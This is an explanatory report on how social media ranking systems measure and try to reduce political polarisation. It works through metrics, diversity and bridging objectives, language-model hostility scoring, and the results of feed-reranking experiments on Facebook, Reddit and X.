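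Under one definition, polarisation is high when linked users hold very different beliefs. The score is the sum of the distances between linked users' beliefs, divided by the square of the number of users. Suppose beliefs range from −1 to 1, with two people at each extreme, and each person follows only the one who agrees with them. The two pairs are perfect echo chambers, but the score is 0. If each person instead followed one opponent, the score would rise to 0.5. The variance of beliefs is 1 in both cases, the highest possible on this scale.

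The survey adds that a polarised network must also be split into like-minded clusters, but such clusters lower the score. The formula is closer to a measure of disagreement between linked users, which the polarisation–disagreement index in the next section treats as a separate term. Because the formula divides by the number of possible pairs of users, the score also shrinks towards zero as a network grows, unless the number of links per user grows with it.

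Measures with similar names can work differently. Gentzkow and Shapiro's isolation index rises as the two sides separate, but Wang and colleagues' "ideological isolation index" falls as a user becomes more isolated, because it adds the distance between the user's beliefs and their feed to the variety within the feed. Wang and colleagues also reverse the probabilities in the random-walk score, using the chance that a walk starting on one side ends on another instead of the chance that a walk ending on one side started on another. Both versions give the same score in a symmetrical network, but if 90% of walks from X and 50% of walks from Y end on the side where they began, the original score is 0.48 and the reversed one is 0.40.

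Wang and colleagues cite a systematic review that traces much of the disagreement about whether echo chambers exist to differences in what studies measure. Some measure exposure, others networks or attitudes, so their results can differ even when each study is done correctly.

### Inferring opinions from clicks

Most platforms do not know their users' opinions, so researchers often infer them from behaviour. A common measure of a user's leaning is the number of likes for one side's posts minus the number for the other's, divided by the total number of likes. Wang and colleagues credit this measure to Brugnoli and others, and it works like the slant score in Haroon and colleagues' YouTube audit. But likes depend on what the recommender showed. Suppose someone with no political preference likes one in ten of the posts they see, whatever the party. If their feed contains 90 right-wing posts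 and 10 left-wing ones, they will like about nine and one, giving them a leaning of 0.8 towards the right. A researcher who then compared the feed with this inferred leaning would find a close match and might mistake the user for a committed conservative in a filter bubble.

Dividing likes by exposure would correct the measure in this example, since the user likes 10% of the posts from each side. But outside researchers rarely have exposure data. A platform that tried to lower polarisation as measured by likes could also succeed by changing what it showed people, without changing their opinions.

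The score is also misleading for users with few likes. A user with only one like must score −1 or 1, so a population of indifferent people with one like each would appear as two extreme camps, with a bimodality coefficient of 1. Requiring a minimum number of likes reduces this error but leaves out the least active users, who may also be the least partisan.

### Surveys and party systems

Surveys measure attitudes more directly, and the feeling thermometer can detect hostility that doesn't show up in networks. But surveys are slow and expensive, while a platform collects clicks constantly and at almost no cost. If thermometer gaps have a standard deviation of 40 points, an experiment would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. The Facebook experiment on chronological feeds had roughly that many people in total. A platform that tests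 many ranking changes a year could not run such a survey for each of them. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't.

Many of these measures also assume two sides, because so much of the research is American. In a country with five parties, researchers must merge the parties into two blocs before calculating an isolation index like Gentzkow and Shapiro's. Garimella and colleagues left discussions with more than two sides to later work. A single left–right scale also loses information, since two parties that agree on taxes but disagree sharply on immigration may land at the same point.

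The thermometer gap also becomes ambiguous when there are more than two parties. Suppose a voter rates their own party at 80, its coalition partner at 70 and a third party at 10. The gap is 10 if "the other side" means the coalition partner and 70 if it means the third party. Averaging the ratings of the two other parties gives a gap of 40, but weighting that average by votes gives a gap of 25 if the coalition partner has three times as many voters as the third party. A country could appear more or less polarised than the United States depending on which calculation a researcher chose.

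## How can these outcomes be written into a ranking objective?

A platform can add variety to its ranking objective as an extra term or a fixed limit, and for one user's feed this takes only simple arithmetic. Polarisation is harder to include because it depends on what many people see or think. Researchers have tried to represent it with models of how opinions spread, with approval from people who usually disagree, and with scores for hostile content or survey answers. A recommender can improve any of these proxies without reducing polarisation.

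### Adding variety to one user's feed

An earlier example had a user who clicks on 60% of items from source A and 50% of items from source B. A recommender that maximised clicks gave all ten slots to A. The platform can prevent this by rewarding variety. If A gets a share a of the slots, the expected number of clicks is 10 × (0.6a + 0.5(1 − a)) = 5 + a, and the new objective is

5 + a + w × H(a)

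Here H(a) is the Shannon entropy of the slots in bits, and w is the number of clicks the platform would give up for one more bit. The best share is the one at which a little more of A would gain exactly as much in clicks as it lost in entropy:

1 = w × log₂(a ÷ (1 − a)), which gives a = 2^(1/w) ÷ (1 + 2^(1/w))

With w = 0.5, A gets 80% of the slots and the platform loses 0.2 clicks. With w = 2, A gets 59% and the platform loses about 0.4 clicks. A ten-slot feed would have eight A items and two B items at w = 0.5, and six A items and four B items at w = 2. If w is below about 0.21, even one B item loses more in clicks than it adds in weighted variety, so the feed stays entirely A.

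The entropy term does not depend on how much the user likes each source. If this user clicked on only 5% of B items, a weight of 2 would still give B 13% of the slots.

Entropy also requires categories. A common alternative rewards the distance between items. The recommender first takes a list of candidates from its usual ranking, then fills the slots one at a time with the item that has the highest value of

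(1 − λ) × relevance + λ × average distance from the items already chosen

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of variety. Suppose two articles from A have relevance scores of 0.60 and 0.58, and one from B has 0.50. Articles from the same source are 0.2 apart and articles from different sources are 1 apart. With λ = 0.2, the best A article comes first. The other A article then scores 0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.504, while the B article scores 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 and takes second place.

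This is a form of re-ranking, which reorders items that another ranking has already selected. Computer scientists call it greedy because it makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead. It may miss the best list overall, but it needs fewer than a thousand calculations to choose ten items from 100, while an exhaustive search would have to compare about 17 trillion possible selections.

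### Matching a person's past tastes

Calibrated recommendations aim for the mix of content that a person has chosen before, instead of as much variety as possible. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, credit the term to a 2018 paper by Harald Steck. In Steck's example, someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get recommendations that are about 70% romance and 30% action. The objective for a list is

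(1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × KL(p, q)

KL(p, q) = the sum of p(g) × log₂(p(g) ÷ q(g)) over all genres g

Here p(g) is the genre's share of the person's history and q(g) is its share of the list. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes match. The table gives its value for four lists that this viewer might receive. (The calculation blends 1% of p into q to avoid dividing by zero.)

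| Romance films in the list | Action films in the list | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.12 |

Adding the first action film removes most of the penalty, so calibration strongly discourages dropping a minor interest. But the penalty rises again for an even split, although that list is the most varied of the four. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that calibration can reduce diversity for someone whose past choices were all of one kind.

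Most of the surveyed systems calibrate by re-ranking, usually starting from the 100 most relevant items. A smaller pool limits the loss of relevance but leaves fewer ways to match the person's tastes. The greedy method works reasonably well here too. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023) proves that, when each item has a single genre, the greedy method achieves at least two-thirds of the best possible score on one measure of calibration.

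Calibration also depends on a history that the recommender helped to create. Suppose the user from the 60/50 example starts with an even feed, and each day's feed then matches the previous day's clicks. The user likes A slightly more, so A gets 55% of the clicks on the first day and 55% of the slots on the second. With that larger share of the slots, A gets 59% of the second day's clicks. The ratio of A to B grows by a fifth each day, and after ten updates A has 86% of the slots. Calibrating to the user's click rate for each source, instead of the number of clicks, would keep A at 55%.

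### Setting hard limits

A platform can also fix the minimum and maximum share of each kind of content. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, did this for bandit algorithms, which learn what a user likes by trying different items and recording the response. These algorithms gradually concentrate on whatever gets the best response. For each group of content, the researchers required that

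minimum ≤ probability of showing an item from the group ≤ maximum

at every step and for every type of user. In their example, neither Republican-leaning nor Democratic-leaning articles may exceed 75%. A Republican reader would then get at least 25% Democratic-leaning articles, but the algorithm could still choose the ones that this reader was most likely to click on.

In the 60/50 example, a limit of 75% would reduce expected clicks from 6 to 5.75. Using simulated data and a dataset of news readers, Celis and colleagues limited how far the probability of seeing a group of content could differ between types of user. Limiting the difference to 75 percentage points reduced revenue by roughly 5%.

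*Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and Vishnoi, 2018) presents a demonstration that shows an ordinary personalised news feed next to one with limits on liberal and conservative content. Users can set the limits.

Limits are easier to explain and check than a weight on entropy, because anyone with the data can count the articles. But the recommender still maximises clicks within those limits. If the most infuriating opposing articles attract the most clicks, it will fill the required 25% with them. Jonathan Stray, interviewed in *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (Hendrix, 2021), suggested showing people material from the other side only if it is civil.

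### Goals that depend on everyone's feed

All of these methods can work on one user at a time. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) explains why ordinary ranking can too. Ordinary ranking maximises the total relevance of all users' lists, and one user's list does not affect the value of another's, so the recommender can reach the highest possible total by sorting each list separately.

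Some goals do not allow this. Suppose articles a₁ and a₂ support a new airport, and b₁ and b₂ oppose it. A news app can show its two groups of readers the same articles or different ones.

| | Group 1 sees | Group 2 sees | Each reader's viewpoints | Articles in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | a₁, b₁ | a₂, b₂ | Half for, half against | None |
| Shared | a₁, b₁ | a₁, b₁ | Half for, half against | All |

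Every reader gets the same balance of viewpoints in both cases, so any objective that sums individual viewpoint diversity gives both the same score. But only in the second case could a reader from each group discuss an article they had both seen, which matters for Sunstein's argument that citizens need some shared experiences.

The app could give every reader a bonus for seeing a₁ and b₁, but its editors would then have to decide in advance which articles people should share. Suppose they want to reward sharing whichever pair it involves. The value is 1 if both groups see pair 1 or both see pair 2, and 0 if they see different pairs. If this value were the sum of a term g₁ for group 1 and a term g₂ for group 2, then

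V(1, 1) + V(2, 2) = g₁(1) + g₂(1) + g₁(2) + g₂(2) = V(1, 2) + V(2, 1)

where V(1, 2) is the value when group 1 sees pair 1 and group 2 sees pair 2. The left side is 1 + 1 = 2 and the right side is 0 + 0 = 0, so no such terms exist. An objective of this kind is a joint-outcome objective. Its value depends on what many users see or think together, and it is not a sum of one term per user.

A recommender can still use a joint objective to rank articles for one person, by estimating how much each article would add to the total given what everyone else sees. Suppose a reader has a 9% chance of clicking on a₁ and a 10% chance of clicking on a₂, and the app adds a bonus of 0.02 times the share of other readers who have seen the article. If 80% have seen a₁ and none have seen a₂, a₁ scores 0.09 + 0.016 = 0.106 and ranks above a₂, which scores 0.10. If only 10% have seen a₁, it scores 0.092 and ranks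 below a₂. The best order for this reader therefore depends on other people's feeds. The bonus also makes popular articles more popular, so too large a weight would reduce aggregate diversity.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, draws a related distinction between two perspectives on cooperation. From the individual perspective, the aim is to help one person or machine achieve its goals among others. From the planner perspective, the aim is to improve the welfare of a whole interacting population, for instance by changing its institutions or infrastructure. The paper gives social media as an example of such infrastructure. A feed that serves each reader perfectly can still fail from the planner perspective.

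*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) expresses the planner's aims as a social choice function, a formula that scores the outcome for everyone. The function can penalise filter bubbles or polarisation even if no user cares about them. The paper describes a bubble of electro-house fans as harmless, but says it may be a problem if large groups never see each other's perspective on an important political issue. Whoever writes the function must therefore judge which differences matter. According to the paper, predicting long-term social effects would require a very sophisticated model, so simpler proxies, such as the overlap between what people consume, are likely to be more practical.

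A joint objective can be useful even when each user cares only about their own feed. In the paper's example, five users prefer one creator and three prefer another, and a creator with fewer than four users quits. If the recommender gives everyone their favourite, the second creator quits and three users permanently lose the creator they prefer. If it instead sends the second creator one of the other five users, who likes both creators almost equally, that creator stays and user satisfaction falls very little.

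A requirement that depends on everyone's feed can also fail to prevent echo chambers. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a common rule that each group of items must receive a minimum average exposure across all users. A platform could satisfy this rule by splitting exposure equally between left-wing and right-wing articles, while still showing every reader only their own side's articles.

### Modelling how opinions spread

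To optimise polarisation itself, a recommender needs some way to predict how its choices will affect opinions. Many researchers use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people hold on to an initial opinion but are also influenced by others. If sᵢ is person i's initial opinion, zᵢ is the opinion they express and wᵢⱼ is the strength of person j's influence on them, then

zᵢ = (sᵢ + the sum of wᵢⱼ × zⱼ) ÷ (1 + the sum of wᵢⱼ)

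Everyone updates their opinions repeatedly until the opinions stop changing. A ranking can alter how strongly one person influences another by showing one person's posts to the other more or less often.

Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis built an objective from this model in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (2018). Polarisation is the sum of squared differences between each person's expressed opinion and the average opinion. Disagreement is the squared difference between two linked people's expressed opinions, multiplied by the strength of their link and summed over all linked pairs. The polarisation–disagreement index is the sum of the two.

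If two people have initial opinions of 1 and −1 and a link of strength w between them, their expressed opinions settle at 1 ÷ (1 + 2w) and −1 ÷ (1 + 2w).

| Strength of link | Expressed opinions | Polarisation | Disagreement | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 and −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 and −0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.4 |

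A platform that sought only to minimise disagreement between connected users could cut the links between those who disagree. Disagreement would fall to zero, but polarisation would be at its highest. Chitra and Musco studied this problem in *Analyzing the Impact of Filter Bubbles on Social Network Polarization* (2020). They modelled opinion dynamics with an administrator who adjusts the strength of links to reduce disagreement, and simulated the result on networks from Reddit and Twitter. Even fairly small adjustments could create filter bubbles and increase polarisation. A slight change to the administrator's objective greatly weakened this effect while hardly increasing disagreement.

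The index avoids this mistake by counting polarisation too. But it keeps falling as the link gets stronger and reaches zero only when everyone agrees, so it has the same problem with unanimity as variance does. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2018) addresses this problem by treating both very high and very low polarisation as undesirable, measuring it by how much a recommender's predicted ratings vary between users. Its method adds artificial ratings to the recommender's training data to raise or lower this variation. However, predicted ratings are only the recommender's estimates, so they can change while people's opinions stay the same.

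### Steering opinions over time

More recent work treats the recommender as a controller that observes users, changes what they see and observes them again. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate this with opinions between 0 and 1, where each recommendation moves a user's opinion part of the way towards the recommended content's position. If the recommender shows content at 1 to users above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, small differences grow quickly. When each recommendation closes a tenth of the distance, users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten recommendations.

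In simulations of 100 users, replacing more of the recommendations with random ones reduced both polarisation and engagement. A little randomness may not reduce polarisation much in this model. If a fifth of recommendations are random, a user above 0.5 sees an average position of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Unless chance carries them across the midpoint early on, that user will eventually settle around 0.9, and a user below 0.5 around 0.1.

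The size of the loss in engagement is also doubtful. De Pasquale and colleagues assume that engagement is proportional to the user's opinion multiplied by the content's position, so a user with an opinion of 0.1 would engage more with content at 1 than with content at 0, which is closer to their view. That contradicts the rule that people engage with what they agree with. They acknowledge that real users also engage with posts that offend them. They suggest that a ranking could lose less engagement than random selection does by choosing items that offer a new viewpoint but otherwise match the user's tastes.

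They also warn that varied recommendations may do little if people mostly talk to like-minded friends. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the social network in its recommender, which averages the opinions of everyone within d steps of a user and offers the content closest to that average. With d = 0, it uses only the user's own opinion. Setting d = 1 adds the opinions of people who influence the user directly, and d = 2 adds those of the people who influence them.

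The simulation had 600 users and 50 creators who adapted to their audiences. With d = 0, users gathered in distinct clusters around creators. With d = 6, the clusters weakened, but users were much less satisfied because the content was further from their own opinions. Setting d = 3 greatly reduced clustering and kept satisfaction high.

The best value would probably differ on a real platform. Each simulated user had about 11 direct influences, so three steps could reach much of the 600-user network. The method would also change little for someone whose friends, and friends' friends, all agreed with them. A second simulation used a real Facebook network of 4,039 people, but the researchers had to invent those people's opinions.

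To include polarisation in its ranking objective, a platform would need to know who influences whom, how strongly, and what each person thinks. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale et al., 2024) reduces these requirements with a method that needs only clicks. The method minimises a function that combines lost engagement with a weighted polarisation term. But it assumes that opinions settle before the recommender updates the feed again, whereas a real feed changes many times a day.

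A more serious weakness is the Friedkin–Johnsen model's assumption that any contact brings people closer together. An optimiser that relied on this assumption would show Democrats more posts from Republicans, even if those posts were insults. The audit by Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking showed people more posts from opponents and made them feel worse about the other side.

An objective defined on opinions also rewards a recommender for changing them. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) trained a simulated recommender to depolarise its users. It first showed users on the far right a range of content to identify their views, then showed them right-wing content until they were likely enough to click on something milder. It moved users' beliefs into three narrower regions, but was least successful with users at the extremes,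 who tended to leave before their beliefs had moved far. A recommender that maximises long-term clicks has the same incentive to change users, but in this study the designers chose the direction of the change.

### Rewarding approval across a divide

Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree, without needing to predict how anyone's opinions will change. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define the goal as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, and stress that this does not mean making everyone agree. People can approve of an opponent's argument because it is fair or well informed and still reject its conclusion.

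Multiplying two groups' approval rates also gives a joint objective, because the product is high only if both groups approve. Suppose 80% of left-wing users and 10% of right-wing users like one post, while 45% of each group like another. If the groups are the same size, 45% of all users like each post, so a count of likes ranks them equally. The product ranks the second post higher, at 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20, compared with 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the first.

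The best-known working system is Community Notes on X, formerly called Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X then shows the notes that people with different viewpoints found helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues published the rating model in *Birdwatch* (2022):

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The general tendency of ratings is μ, and iᵤ is how generous rater u is. The viewpoint numbers fᵤ and fₙ describe the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint is iₙ. In the 2022 version, the system showed a note only if its iₙ was at least 0.40.

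The model finds the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty on large values. It uses no labels for who is on the left or right. The penalty is heavier for iₙ than for the viewpoint numbers, so the model attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible.

In this invented example, 80 left-wing raters with fᵤ = −1 and 20 right-wing raters with fᵤ = 1 judge two notes. For simplicity, μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0) and there is no penalty.

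| | Left-wing raters who approve | Right-wing raters who approve | All raters who approve | fₙ | iₙ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note 1 | 90% | 10% | 74% | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Note 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

For note 1, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.4) = 0.9 for left-wing raters and 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.4) = 0.1 for right-wing ones, which matches their ratings. Note 1 would win a simple vote, but its iₙ of 0.3 is too low, so the system shows only note 2.

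To rank a whole feed with this model, a platform could calculate the same number for each post, weight it and add it to the engagement score. The platform would need many ratings from each side, and because people can't rate a post until they have seen it, new posts would need predicted ratings. Likes could replace ratings of helpfulness, but people like posts for many reasons unrelated to trust.

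### How bridging can fail

Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of puppy videos, which people of all parties like. A feed full of them would score well on diverse approval without improving political debate. The platform could apply the bridging score only to political posts, but it would then have to decide what counts as political. They also ask what "bridging-bait" would look like once creators learned to write for the score. It might be bland statements that nobody could object to.

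Raters can also deceive the system. Suppose ten left-wing activists spend weeks rating notes as right-wing users would, until the model gives them an fᵤ of 1. They then approve note 1. Approval among apparently right-wing raters rises from 2 out of 20 to 12 out of 30, or 40%, and iₙ rises to (0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 2 − 0.2 = 0.45, so the note passes. A platform can make this harder by requiring more ratings or looking for accounts that act together, but the basic model estimates fᵤ from a rater's past ratings whether or not they were sincere.

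A model with one viewpoint number per person can miss other divides. Suppose a tenth of the raters on each side belong to a religious minority, and all of them reject a note that 80% of the other raters approve. Approval is then 72% on each side, so iₙ is 0.52 and the note passes easily. Ovadya and Thorburn raise a similar worry about prejudices that the left and right share. Adding more viewpoint numbers might help, but someone would then have to decide which divides the ranking should bridge.

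### Scoring content for hostility

A platform can also penalise posts that seem likely to increase hostility. Jia, Lam and colleagues proposed doing this with "societal objective functions" in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2024). They started with anti-democratic attitudes, which political scientists already measure with surveys and which include partisan animosity and support for partisan violence. They turned the definitions of these attitudes into instructions for a language model, which scored how strongly each post promoted them. They then ranked high-scoring posts lower.

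The researchers first scored posts by hand and showed differently ranked feeds to 1,380 American partisans. Moving high-scoring posts down reduced partisan animosity by 0.25 standard deviations, and removing them reduced it by 0.20. Neither made people's experience of the feed worse. The language model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the manual scores, and when a further experiment on 558 people used the model's scores, animosity again fell by 0.25 standard deviations. The experiments were short and used feeds the researchers had assembled, so they show that the scores are related to immediate feelings but not that a platform could produce a lasting change.

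The method needs only a post's text, so it can score a post before anyone has seen it. Although its target is an outcome for the whole population, it gives each post a fixed score and adds up the scores. It therefore assumes that a post has much the same effect on everyone, whatever else they see.

Errors in scoring hostility can penalise legitimate criticism. In the first section's example, an attack on a politician's record scored 0.263 and a festival photograph scored 0.160. Suppose X used a model to rate each post's hostility from 0 to 1, then subtracted 0.2 times that rating from the post's score. If the model rated the attack 0.1, the attack's total would be 0.243 and it would stay first. If the model mistook the attack for an expression of hatred and rated it 0.6, the total would be 0.143 and the photograph would overtake it. If the model made such mistakes more often with one party's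 vocabulary, the ranking would favour the other party.

Writers could also avoid the penalty by expressing contempt through sarcasm, memes or coded phrases. Stray told Hendrix that these always cause problems for automated classifiers, but thought the technology could, on average, distinguish civil arguments from hostile ones. Language models have improved a great deal since that interview in 2021, but they have also become better at helping people rephrase insults.

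### Predicting survey answers

*Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021) proposes that platforms continuously monitor measures such as the feeling thermometer. They could use the results to judge new features, and possibly as an objective for the ranking algorithm. Ovadya and Thorburn explain that a platform could do this without asking people about every post. It could survey a small share of users, link their answers to what they had recently seen, and train a model to predict how other content would affect other people. The ranking algorithm would then add the predicted effect to each post's score.

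Stray mainly argues that a recommender that maximises engagement can accidentally learn to exploit division if its objective leaves out conflict. Stray told Hendrix that platforms might have to include polarisation in the objective to prevent this, but called the idea of machines that learn how to move each person in a chosen direction "kind of a scary thought".

The effect of a single post is too small to measure this way. Detecting a one-point difference in the thermometer gap takes about 25,000 people in each group, as the previous section calculated. The number needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting an effect of 0.01 points would take about 250 million people in each group. A platform would instead have to estimate the effects of broad types of content or of many posts together.

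The platform would also need to vary people's feeds at random. Otherwise the model's estimate of the posts' effect could include hostility that people already had when they chose to follow angry accounts.

*The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* recommends that, in sensitive contexts, platforms stop optimising for signals such as comments, shares and time spent. This is a simpler step that needs no model of anyone's feelings. It removes one reason for the ranking to favour conflict, but it does not reward anything better instead.

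### When a measure becomes the target

Minimising the gap between thermometer ratings of the two parties can reward the wrong change, even when the ratings are accurate. Suppose users rate their own party at 75 and the other party at 25. A feed that made them think better of their opponents could raise the second rating to 40 and reduce the gap from 50 to 35. A feed that made them disgusted with their own party could lower the first rating to 60 and produce the same gap. The objective would score both results equally, and stories about scandals may be easier to find than stories that build goodwill.

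The average can also improve because people leave. If 90 users have a gap of 40 and ten have a gap of 90, the average is 45. If those ten quit because the feed annoys them, the platform's average falls to 40, although nobody's feelings have changed. A platform can avoid this error by continuing to survey people who leave. It can avoid the other error by targeting feelings towards opponents instead of the gap.

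These are cases of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. An imperfect measure can still be useful. Suppose posts' bridging scores correlate at 0.5 with their true effect on trust, and both follow a bell curve. The top 1% of posts by score would have an average effect about 1.3 standard deviations above that of a typical post. If creators then learned to raise their scores without building trust, and the correlation fell to 0.1, the advantage would shrink to about 0.3 standard deviations. A test run before creators adapted would therefore greatly overstate the ranking's later benefit.

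An intervention can also improve one good measure while worsening another. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence. A platform that tracked only animosity would have counted it as a success. They recommend a broad set of measures, each covering a different part of the goal. Some of these need to stay out of the ranking objective, because a measure that the recommender is maximising cannot serve as an independent check on the result.

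## What happened when feeds were changed to reduce polarisation?

Researchers have reduced affective polarisation by changing people's feeds, but only slightly. Moving hostile political posts up or down X's feed changed how participants felt about the other party by about two degrees on the feeling thermometer. Five new rankings, tested on Facebook, Reddit and X, narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 points (the average gap was about 40 points). Experiments that simply showed people more content from the other political side had mixed results.

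### Showing people the other side

If echo chambers cause polarisation, exposure to opposing views should reduce it. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested this on Twitter in late 2017, in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They offered Democrats and Republicans $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account for Democrats retweeted 24 messages a day from conservative politicians, commentators and media organisations, and the account for Republicans did the same with liberal sources. Participants rated their agreement with ten policy statements on a seven-point scale before and after the month.

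Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which was not statistically significant. The estimated shift was 0.60 points among the 53 Republicans who could answer every question about the account's posts. The method attributes the whole group's shift to these people, so the larger figure is not separate evidence of a stronger effect.

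*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) reports a 2018 experiment in which Facebook users were invited to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, or four conservative ones, such as Fox News. About half subscribed to at least one. Two months later, people who had been offered the other side's outlets were 0.03 standard deviations less affectively polarised than people offered their own side's. The gap between how warmly they rated their own party and the other party on a feeling thermometer was 0.58 degrees smaller, or an estimated 0.96 degrees smaller among those who subscribed.

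The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Bail and colleagues measured opinions on policy, while Levy found a change in feelings about the parties but none in political opinions. Someone can become more convinced that taxes are too high and also come to think better of people who disagree.

The two studies also used different content. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points out that Levy used news outlets. The accounts in Bail and colleagues' study retweeted many politicians and commentators, who tend to be more polarised than ordinary voters. A Republican who reads a liberal newspaper's report on a hurricane may react differently from one who reads a Democratic senator's attack on Republicans.

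The comparison groups also differed. Levy compared news from the other side with news from one's own, so the difference could partly reflect own-side news making people more polarised. Comparisons with people who were offered no outlets suggest that the other side's news accounted for most of the difference, but these are less reliable because those people were more likely to complete the final survey. Bail and colleagues compared their accounts with no account, so they could not rule out that Republicans were reacting to more politics of any kind, or to seeing more posts by women and ethnic minorities.

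Levy also found that Facebook's ranking worked against the experiment. Participants who subscribed to outlets from the other side saw substantially fewer posts from those outlets than participants who subscribed to like-minded outlets saw from theirs. This is a filter bubble in the strict sense, since both groups had subscribed in the same way.

In *Nudging the recommendation algorithm increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (2023), Muhammed Haroon and others tried to get YouTube to recommend more news by playing balanced news videos in the background on participants' computers for a month. Participants watched more news, from a wider political range, but their attitudes did not detectably change. The experiment was much smaller than Levy's, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.03 standard deviations.

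### Moving hostile posts up or down

A ranking can also target hostility, whichever side it comes from. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the study in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model there checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the posts in participants' usual feeds.

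The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, they moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, they added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics and came from other participants' feeds. Both experiments lasted ten days, and the feeds stayed unchanged for the first three. The table compares each treatment group with its control group.

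| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who completed the experiment | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed in the feed (0–100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, surveyed in the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

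The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first experiment's final survey runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost nothing. But the two separate experiments changed the feed in opposite directions, and feelings also moved in opposite directions, which would be unlikely if hostile posts had no effect. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so probably few were giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

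A 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size, which is odd. This may be partly because the added posts all matched the participant's politics, whereas the posts moved down could come from either side. The estimates may also be too noisy to compare. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it cannot show whether the warmer feelings lasted.

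Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. When they moved hostile posts down, participants liked 4.2% of posts instead of 5.0% and reposted 0.5% instead of 0.7%. These differences would matter to a platform, but the experiment was too small to tell whether they were real. The researchers had also told participants to use X every day, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would visit a calmer feed less often.

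### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The organisers invited other researchers to propose new rankings and asked a panel of academics to judge the entries. They tested three of the winning designs and two of their own choosing. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension re-ranked the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American participants. The final sample was 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' usual rankings as a control group.

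"Uprank Bridging" reordered posts and comments without adding or removing any. It used software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which scores text for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The ranking put items with the highest average score on six such qualities first. (This differs from bridging-based ranking as the previous section defined it, because nobody from either side has to approve of the post.)

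"Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" used the same average but also penalised bad qualities:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Divisive persuasion covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Toxicity covers insults, threats, attacks on people's identity and general rudeness. Suppose a well-argued post about immigration that insults its opponents scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.6 for divisive persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity, while a mild personal story scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The first ranking would put the immigration post on top, with 0.6 against 0.5, while the second would put the story on top, with 0.4 against 0.1. Both rankings moved items by an average of about 15 places in a list of 50.

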